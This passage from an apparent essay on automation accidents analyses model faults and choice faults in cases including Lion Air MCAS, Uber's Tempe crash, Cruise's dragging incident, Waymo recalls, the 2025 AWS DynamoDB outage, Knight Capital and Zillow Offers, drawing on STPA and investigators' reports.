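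Pushing the nose down is the right response to a dangerously high angle of attack, so MCAS did not make a choice fault given the reading it received. Whether the error was upstream depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. The false reading came from outside MCAS, but if we count the whole aircraft as the system, a correct reading was available from the other sensor, and the failure to use it was a model fault. Boeing later redesigned how the sensors work with MCAS.

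The pilots also lacked information. The 737 MAX should have displayed an "AOA DISAGREE" message when its two sensors differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds, but the display software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about 20% of airlines had chosen and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020. The pilots saw messages that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the first officer spent several minutes finding and reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed. Neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS.

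The crew of the previous flight had faced the same problem and stopped it by switching off the electric stabiliser trim. Their report to the maintenance staff omitted this step and the stall warning that had lasted throughout the flight. KNKT also considered the design and certification of MCAS inadequate. The committee listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). Five months after the accident, a similar malfunction caused a 737 MAX to crash in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

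### Trucks, robots and rental cars

Machines on the ground make similar mistakes, though these are usually recorded in much less detail. Leveson and Thomas describe a case in which nobody was injured. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry and turned the engines off, the ferry's movement triggered the devices. Nobody could drive the cars off, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The devices had correctly detected movement, but their designers had treated movement with the engine off as a sign of theft. That is usually reasonable, but it is wrong on a ferry.

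Large mines use autonomous haul trucks, which share roads with vehicles driven by people. In 2014 one of these trucks collided with a manned water cart at a mine in Western Australia. By the state mining regulator's account, the truck turned across the cart's path, and the cart's driver did not know the route the control system had assigned to the truck. The false belief was at least partly the driver's. Leveson cites earlier research suggesting that accidents are most likely where two controllers share a process or meet at a boundary, because their decisions can conflict. When a control system and a driver share a road, each needs an accurate model of the other as well as of the road.

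In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable-sorting centre in South Korea grabbed a robotics company worker who had been checking its sensor and crushed him against a conveyor belt. The news agency Yonhap reported that the robot had apparently mistaken him for a box of peppers.

That description may overstate what the robot could perceive. If its camera system classified objects as boxes or people, it could have misclassified the man, which would be a model fault. But a simpler robot may close its gripper on anything that blocks a sensor at the pick-up point. Such a robot would have no representation of people, and better recognition of boxes would not have helped. Only the robot's program and sensor data could show which description is correct. In either case, an interlock that cut the power when somebody came within reach would not have depended on the robot recognising a person.

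### Systems without machine learning

Engineers wrote the A320's landing conditions, Schiaparelli's height calculation and the logic of MCAS by hand, without machine learning, and the anti-theft device followed a simple rule. A system can therefore act on a false picture of the world without a learned model, and replacing a neural network with explicit rules would not by itself prevent such accidents.

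These cases are also easier to diagnose than failures of neural networks. An investigator can read the rule, look up the sensor's value and calculate what the software must have concluded. With a neural network, researchers can disagree even about what its model of the world contains, as they did about the network trained on taxi routes in Manhattan.

The comparison with AI agents has limits. A fixed rule gives the same result whenever the same readings recur, so engineers can often correct it permanently once they find the mistake, but an AI agent may act differently on two identical occasions. An agent can also look for information that nobody planned for it to use, whereas Schiaparelli's software could run only the checks its engineers had written. STPA is harder to apply to an AI agent because analysts have to list the beliefs that could lead to each dangerous command. That list is short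 for a brake unit, but an agent with access to a whole computer could be wrong about almost anything on it.

### Whether a wrong process model explains too much

Leveson writes that accidents caused by interactions between components "can usually be explained in terms of incorrect process models". Critics can object that this is true of almost any accident, because whenever a controller does something harmful, we can describe a false belief that would have made the action sensible. Leveson's own examples range from a ferry captain who thought the doors were closed to satellite launcher developers who each thought someone else was testing the software with the actual flight data. Her definition of a process model strengthens the objection because it includes the relationships that should hold between variables, so an investigator could call a bad rule a wrong belief.

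In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson and Thomas list other causes of unsafe control alongside flaws in the controller's process model, which is its picture of the system it controls. The controller itself can fail, its decision procedure can be flawed, or another controller can give it unsafe instructions. In one of their examples, a crew receives a correct fault warning but leaves the brake unit on because the operating procedures do not tell them to switch it off. The crew's picture of the aircraft is accurate, but the procedure is flawed. In other examples, the command is right but has no effect because a valve fails, hydraulic pressure is too low, or the wheels slide on a wet runway.

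Investigators can also hold the explanation to a stricter standard by requiring a named variable, the value the controller used, the true value, and a reason to think the true value would have led to a different command. The Schiaparelli crash meets this standard, because the software used a large negative height when the lander was 3.7 km up, and the true height would have kept the thrusters on. Lion Air 610 also meets it, because an identified sensor was off by 21 degrees. Warsaw is a weaker case, because the software had the correct state of both struts and the dispute is about what should count as a landing. For the South Korean robot, the public account gives neither the variable nor its value.

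The objection still applies to claims about frequency. Leveson says that accidents "most often result from" a mismatch between process models and reality, but a count of such accidents would depend on how loosely the investigators applied the term. The better evidence for the method comes from comparisons with older techniques. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that the older techniques found and many more. The handbook does not give the data behind this, and Leveson developed the method herself. Even if the result is right, it shows that STPA helps engineers find more possible causes in a design, not which causes occur most often.

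## Accident investigations of driverless cars

Like the aircraft and the Mars lander, driverless cars follow many hand-written rules, but they also rely on trained neural networks to recognise what is on the road and predict where it will go. The cars record their sensor readings, classifications and plans many times a second, so investigators can often reconstruct the software's picture of its surroundings just before a crash.

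### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash.

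The car's software sorted each object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or other. It predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. If the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. The table is based on data from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

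| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
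| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg's successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, but each time the software had collected a few of them, it reclassified her and started collecting again. When it kept a class long enough to predict her movement, it assumed that she was travelling with the traffic, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

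The car's software could classify someone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian, although short accounts of the crash often say it had no category for such a person. It could also predict that the person would cross mid-road, if it classified them as a pedestrian continuously. But it assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, and the NTSB found that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car reported no sensor failures, so this was a model fault.

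By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software was still misclassifying the hazard but had correctly predicted a collision. It did not brake, because Uber had programmed it to wait for one second in an emergency, a delay Uber called "action suppression". Uber introduced the delay because false alarms might have caused violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. It gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

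After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could prevent the collision entirely. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, which it did 0.2 seconds before hitting Herzberg. Uber's engineers had chosen this response in advance. It was a choice fault, because braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

By a rough calculation, the earlier false predictions probably mattered more than the delay. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Braking immediately at the software's maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. To stop completely within both limits, it needed to start braking about two seconds before impact, when it had already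 been detecting her for three and a half seconds.

Slowing down might have been enough to avoid hitting Herzberg, because it would have given her more time to get clear. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her walk to test its emergency braking system. With ideal sensors, the system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The car disabled this system whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands.

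The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. In STAMP's terms, the operator was a second controller, and her picture of the road was out of date. She had looked down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving, and she looked up about one second before impact.

Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's history after reclassifying it and braked to reduce the severity of unavoidable collisions. Uber told investigators that the new software would have identified Herzberg and started to brake more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). This is weak evidence of how the software would perform in other accidents, because the engineers already knew the details of this one.

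### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, oncoming traffic blocked a woman who was crossing against the signal in San Francisco. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the lane of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while pulling over.

Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines both firms' findings into a single timeline.

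| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan suggest a possible collision, which the software does not consider |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 22 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi loses track of her, and from then on recognises her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The software orders the car to brake and steer |
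| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The software responds to the wheel slip by slowing the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the robotaxi accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan until the Nissan hit her. Koopman points out that the robotaxi then behaved as if it had forgotten her, although she was only a few feet away. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided hitting her if it had braked the moment she entered its lane. It braked half a second later, in response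 to an unidentified object in front of it.

The software then misjudged the collision itself. It relied on tracking data from just before the impact, but much of the woman's body was too close for the car's lidar, a laser distance sensor, to detect. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the car could have made an emergency stop in place, but drove on because it mistook the frontal impact for a side collision.

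The car also failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Koopman describes this as a mapping error. If the stored map was wrong, the fault was upstream, but if the car misjudged its own position on a correct map, it was a model fault.

A camera on the left side contradicted the software's picture, showing the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, meaning that everything worked as designed. Under the three questions, the missed legs and the supposed side impact are model faults.

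Moving off again was also a choice fault, because the car did so before it had established what it had hit. The software had ordered the emergency braking on the assumption that the unidentified object might be a person, but the car set off a twentieth of a second after stopping. Cruise designed its cars to clear the road after some collisions, and Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged this design. He argues that the car should have waited for its remote staff. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then. One of them recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps", according to Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) released.

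The car finally stopped in response to wheel slip, although its software never identified the cause of the slip. Without that response, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres. A safeguard that responds to abnormal movement can therefore limit harm even when the system has misinterpreted the situation.

Koopman warns that Cruise wanted to regain public trust, and advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favourably as possible. Exponent nevertheless acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars.

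### An articulated bus and a towed pickup

Two other collisions in 2023 resulted from wrong predictions about joined vehicles. In March, a Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus at about 10 mph after the bus pulled out from a stop and then halted. By Cruise's account, the software represented the bus as two connected sections and predicted the rear section's movement from the front section's. But the rear section was blocking the car's view of the front, so the software relied on an outdated prediction of the front section's movement when it could have reacted to the rear section. The car braked too late. Nobody was hurt, and Cruise recalled the software in 300 cars.

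In December, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, at an angle, so that the pickup stretched across two lanes. A car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo said the unusual angle between the two trucks had caused its software to wrongly predict how the pickup would move. The company recalled the software in 444 cars.

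Both were model faults, because the cars had detected the vehicles in front of them but made wrong assumptions about how those vehicles' parts would move together. The second collision in Phoenix also shows a risk of running the same software in a whole fleet. Every Waymo with that software was liable to misjudge the pickup in the same way, whereas one human driver's mistake would be little evidence that the next driver would make it too.

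### Waymo and school buses

In Texas, as in other US states, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses but then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars' software had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, it could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and make the car drive on.

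The software's conclusion that the bus was trying to get past was a model fault. But a driver must wait for the bus's signals to stop even if this holds up the bus, so moving off was also a choice fault. The update addressed the choice fault by no longer prioritising getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, and reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the behaviour.

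On 12 January 2026, after the repair, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin for a different reason. The car was the first vehicle to stop. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), it then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding.

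The worker's false answer was an upstream fault. The car responded sensibly to being uncertain by stopping and asking. If its own sensors clearly showed the strobing lights and the two stop arms, there was also a model fault, because the software gave the worker's answer too much weight. The NTSB has published only preliminary findings. Changing the software's priorities could not have prevented this incident, because the software was treating the signals as off when the car drove on.

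Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported in November that NHTSA was investigating whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. That could mean the repair was inadequate, that several faults lead to the same behaviour, or both. The Austin case is evidence for at least one additional cause.

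### Flooded roads and construction zones

The clearest faulty decision in these records occurred on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove ahead. The flood swept the car away, according to The Washington Times (2026), but nobody was hurt.

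Losing control in a flood can be fatal, so even a modest probability that the water was too deep was a good reason for the car not to enter. Stopping on a fast road is also risky, because another car may hit the stationary one from behind. This may be why the defect affected only faster roads, where the software could slow the car without stopping it. But the car could have slowed early and stopped short of the water, so the risk of a collision did not justify driving in.

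Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 cars. While it worked on a permanent fix, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This reduced how often the software would have to determine how to respond to a flooded road.

On 18 November 2026, several Waymos got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo suspended its service across the Bay Area, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). If the cars stopped because they detected water, they behaved more safely than in San Antonio, although they blocked other traffic.

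Another Waymo recall, over freeway construction zones, shows how hard it can be to tell model faults from choice faults. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past signs for closed ramps into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo attributed the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards (a choice fault) "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone (a model fault). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) does not specify which fault applied to which car.

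The Phoenix closures had been planned, so better information from Waymo's operations staff could also have kept the cars away. As a remedy, Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, raised their priority over other hazards, and made better use of information about planned closures. It also programmed the cars to slow down whenever they detected a possible construction zone, which offers some protection even when the software cannot confirm that there is one.

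### Crash rates per mile

Investigators choose these cases because something went wrong, so the cases are not evidence of how often driverless cars crash. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports Waymo's claim that its cars have one-twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers do. Waymo made this claim in the statement announcing its school-bus recall. The claim is compatible with the recall, because a car can pass a school bus illegally without hitting anyone.

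Comparing driverless cars with human drivers requires a human benchmark for similar roads and conditions. Waymo can withdraw its cars during storms or keep them off freeways, as it did in 2026, while the human figures may include trips in those conditions, which can make Waymo look safer by comparison. People also fail to report many minor crashes, which has the opposite effect because it makes human drivers look safer than they are. A twelvefold difference leaves considerable room for error, but the exact ratio depends on how analysts handle both biases.

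Comparing the safety of driverless cars with that of human drivers requires data from many miles of driving because serious crashes are rare. The woman in San Francisco was the first pedestrian injured in a collision with a Cruise car in over five million miles, according to Quinn Emanuel's report. If such injuries occur independently and at a constant rate, one injury in that distance gives a 95% confidence interval for the rate from about one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million miles. Cruise's record was therefore too short, both before and after the accident, to establish whether its cars were safer or more dangerous for pedestrians than human drivers.

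Waymo has much more data. In October 2025, NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July and were adding about two million a week. That is enough to make useful estimates for common injuries, but the estimates for deaths are less useful. Human driving in the United States results in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would have only about one death on average over that distance. Waymo's cars still injure pedestrians. In January 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation after one struck a child near an elementary school.

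Miles are also a poor measure of rare hazards. At two million miles a week, the 12 school-bus citations amount to about one per 1.2 million miles, but most of those miles included no stopped school bus. It would be more informative to calculate illegal passes per stopped bus encountered, and to compare that rate with human drivers' at the same stops. Human drivers may not do well in this comparison either. In Austin, five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, four of them before the Waymo moved.

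The total number of errors is also unknown. Uber's test cars had driven the 11-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times before Herzberg's death. On many of those trips, the software may have reclassified people and discarded their earlier positions without consequence, because nobody was crossing in front of the car. Crash statistics include only cases where the software misjudged its surroundings when there was a hazard, and no person or safeguard intervened in time. Researchers would have to compare the cars' recorded predictions with what happened on ordinary trips to find out how often the software was wrong.

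## Incident reports of business automation that acted on wrong records

Most business software acts on records, such as a list of addresses, a count of shares traded or an estimate of a house's value. It has no sensors and often has no other way to check those records. Costly failures at Amazon Web Services, Knight Capital and Zillow involved no language model. The first two are documented step by step, but the cause of Zillow's losses is still disputed.

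### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, runs a database called DynamoDB that many of its other services depend on. Programs connect to DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the numerical address of a load balancer, a machine that distributes requests among servers. The set of load balancers changes constantly, so AWS uses software to keep the addresses up to date.

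AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two parts of this software. The DNS Planner regularly produces a new plan, which lists the load balancers and how much traffic each should get. Three DNS Enactors apply the plans, working independently in case one fails. Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through DynamoDB's addresses, trying again later if another Enactor is busy with the same one.

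Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, one Enactor was unusually slow. The table shows what happened, with invented plan numbers.

| Step | Event | Plan in force at the regional address |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enactor A picks up plan 110 and confirms that it is newer than plan 109 | 109 |
| 2 | A has to retry several addresses, and the Planner meanwhile gets as far as plan 150 | 109 |
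| 3 | Enactor B quickly applies plan 150 to every address | 150 |
| 4 | B starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 150 | 150 |
| 5 | A reaches the regional address and applies plan 110, relying on its earlier check | 110 |
| 6 | B's clean-up deletes plan 110 | None |

The deletion immediately removed every numerical address for DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region, so programs could no longer find the database. It also left the records inconsistent, which prevented any Enactor from applying a newer plan. Engineers had to repair the records by hand.

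Enactor A relied on a check that had become out of date since A made it. A could have checked again, so this was a model fault, like that of the warehouse robot whose map still shows a pallet that a worker has moved. The clean-up had the right age for plan 110 but assumed that an old plan was no longer in use, which is normally safe. AWS doesn't mention any check that a plan was out of use before the clean-up deleted it. Such a check would have prevented the outage, because programs would have received an outdated list of load balancers, many of which might still have worked. Deleting the plan without checking the assumption was a choice fault, although engineers had made that choice in advance.

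The engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 2:25 am, two hours and 37 minutes after the failure. The wider disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, until 2:20 pm. According to heise online's *AWS Outage*, the outage interrupted Amazon's video and music streaming and disabled the messaging service Signal for hours.

### Further errors during the recovery

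Much of the delay came from other AWS systems whose records had become wrong or incomplete. EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers, keeps a lease on each physical server. A lease is a temporary record that the management software must renew every few minutes by checking the server's state. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases began to expire during its outage. Virtual computers already running kept working, but the software would not start new ones on a server without a lease. It returned "insufficient capacity" errors to customers, although the servers were there.

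When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that they timed out before it could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system, and they had all the leases back by 5:28 am.

The load balancers' health checks then sometimes failed on working equipment, because AWS was putting new virtual computers into service before their network settings had arrived. The software removed this equipment from use and put it back after the next successful check. The constant switching overloaded the checking system, which caused delays and led the software to take capacity in whole zones out of service. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 am by switching off the automatic removal.

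AWS's customer support site also failed. Its designers had set it to bypass the account-information system if that system did not respond. During the outage the system did respond, but with invalid information, so the bypass did not activate and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

### How a record goes stale

A record's age matters only in relation to how fast its subject changes. If changes occur at random, on average once every T minutes, the probability that a record is still true after t minutes is

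e^(−t/T)

If a new plan takes effect once a minute on average, a check that is one second old is still valid 98% of the time. This falls to 37% after one minute and below 1% after five. An Enactor that normally finishes within a second could therefore work well for years with a single check at the start.

The formula assumes that delays and changes are unrelated, which may be too optimistic. An AWS Enactor has to wait when another Enactor is updating the same address, so a delayed Enactor is more likely than usual to rely on an outdated check.

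AWS describes the sequence that caused the outage as unlikely, but automated systems repeat operations so often that unlikely sequences can still occur. If one update in a billion went wrong and the system made 1,000 updates a minute, engineers could expect a failure about every two years.

Programmers call this a "time-of-check to time-of-use" error. The usual fix is to combine the check and the change in a single step that nothing can interrupt. The address book would then accept plan 110 only if the plan in force at that moment had a lower number. AWS replaced each plan in one such step, but the Enactor compared the plans' ages before that step began.

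Another remedy is an expiry time, as in EC2's leases. The leases stopped the software from relying on old information about servers, but customers then waited hours for new capacity even though it physically existed. An expiry time works best where doing nothing is safer than acting on outdated information.

After the outage, AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the timing error and add protection against wrong plans. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. This limit reduces the damage if the health checks are wrong.

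### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router received customers' orders, called parent orders, and divided them into smaller child orders for the stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the router failed. It is a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

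The router contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped once the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the router without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed a new program for a New York Stock Exchange scheme. The program reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the program to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

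The scheme started on 1 August. Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were filled but did not pass this on to the router.

In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades, involving over 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume.

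It makes sense to keep sending orders until the customer's request is filled, but without the count of traded shares, Power Peg acted as if there were none. As with the Boeing 737 MAX, whether the fault was upstream depends on where we draw the system's boundary. It was upstream if we consider only the router, which lacked feedback, but it was a model fault if we consider Knight's whole system, which had the right information and did not use it.

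Knight's staff had several chances to intervene. From about 8:01 am, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit was not connected to any system that could stop orders. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

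The engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new program from the seven servers where it was working, and flagged orders began to start Power Peg on those servers as well. They probably removed it because it was the latest change, and undoing the latest change is often a good first response to a fault. It failed here because the engineers, too, had a wrong picture of the system. They had time to act, but they did not know which software was on which server.

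Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 because of stale data. It had used test data for a weekend rehearsal of its disaster plans, and on Monday morning one trading desk was still using that data to produce automatic price quotes. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow and noted that Knight had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

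Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access. According to the settlement, Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If that comparison had been connected to an automatic stop, it would have been an interlock, because it would not have relied on Power Peg's own count. A rough comparison would have been enough, since 212 orders went in and millions came out.

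### Zillow Offers, 2021

Zillow, an American property website, began buying, renovating and reselling houses in 2018 under the name Zillow Offers. It based its offers on the Zestimate, an algorithm's estimate of a home's current value, and on a forecast of how that value would change before Zillow could sell.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On 2 November it announced it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Zillow reduced the stated value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet finished buying.

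Chief executive Rich Barton blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". An outside economist, Ali Wolf, supported this explanation in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*, saying that "COVID broke our models". Zillow also said the business would have needed too much capital to become consistently profitable, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

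Shareholders who sued Zillow put much more of the blame on its managers. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jeremy Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc., et al* (2022), a ruling on whether the case could proceed, describes their allegations. They alleged that in early 2021 Zillow's models underestimated how fast prices were rising, so its offers were too low and it missed its purchasing targets. Managers allegedly responded with "Project Ketchup", which raised offers by an average of 4% to 8% above the price that the algorithm and Zillow's analysts had indicated. Purchases rose from an average of 1,823 homes a quarter to 7,359. The same court's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) gives the alleged increases as up to 7%.

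The shareholders also alleged that Zillow cut what it paid contractors, who then refused jobs. Unrenovated houses piled up, and the longer Zillow held them, the more it stood to lose if the market weakened.

Zillow replied that these increases were no different from any other adjustment to its pricing models. The judge did not settle the point, because at that stage a court has to accept the complaint's allegations as true. On 5 October, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal (*Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger*, 2026). Later that month, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million in cash to settle the lawsuit (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). The agreement still needs a court's approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). It would replace a trial scheduled for September 2027, according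 to the case history in Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. The lawsuit was about whether Zillow had misled investors, so even a verdict might not have established how much of the losses was due to the forecast and how much to the managers.

By a rough calculation, the managers' alleged increases were large enough to account for half or more of Zillow's $304 million write-down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. At that price, an increase of 4% to 8% is $16,000 to $32,000 per home. The write-down, spread over all the homes Zillow bought that quarter, is about $31,000 per home.

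This does not prove that the increases caused it. Many owners might have rejected a lower offer, in which case Zillow would have bought fewer houses. The increases might also have cost little if home prices had kept rising. In the second quarter, Zillow reported a margin of 5.76% per home, and an executive attributed much of it to rising prices.

The dispute is partly about whether the managers had a false belief or made a bad choice. If they thought the models' estimates were still too low, they were trying to correct an error and misjudged the market. If they knew the houses were not worth the price and bought them to meet a target, the fault was in their choice. The higher offers are consistent with both explanations. Former employees quoted in the complaint described an effort to increase purchases, which supports the second, but the models' earlier underestimates gave managers an honest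 reason to raise offers.

### Speed and human intervention

In each case, the automation followed a rule that works when its information is right, but the information was wrong, and the harm grew faster than people corrected it.

| Case | What the automation relied on | What was true | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Plan 110 is newer than the plan in force | Plan 150 was in force | Over 14 hours of disruption |
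| Knight Capital | No count of shares traded, so the order is still open | The order was full | Over $460 million lost in about 45 minutes |
| Zillow Offers | The home will resell for at least a certain price | Many homes were worth less | $304 million write-down, with further losses expected |

Knight's loss depended on how long the router stayed connected. If losses had grown at a steady rate, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million. At AWS, the clean-up deleted the plan instantly, and the hours that followed were spent on repairs. Faster human supervision would not have helped in the same way, and only a check before the deletion could have prevented the harm.

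Zillow's purchases were slow by comparison, at about 105 houses a day, and its managers had plenty of time to intervene, but they lacked timely feedback. A house takes weeks or months to renovate and resell, so Zillow could buy thousands more before it learned what the earlier ones would sell for. Even after it recognised the mistake, it had to buy more houses because it had already signed the contracts.

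The automation's rule was arguably wrong in some of these cases. AWS blames a hidden defect in its software, and Knight's Power Peg was broken. An engineer could say that the rule was wrong because it left out a necessary check, or that the record was wrong because nothing had updated it. Both descriptions fit, much as they do when accident investigators blame a process model. We can name the variable, its true value and the different action that would have followed for AWS and Knight. We can't do this for Zillow because nobody has published what the algorithm alone would have offered for each house.

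### Comparison with learned models

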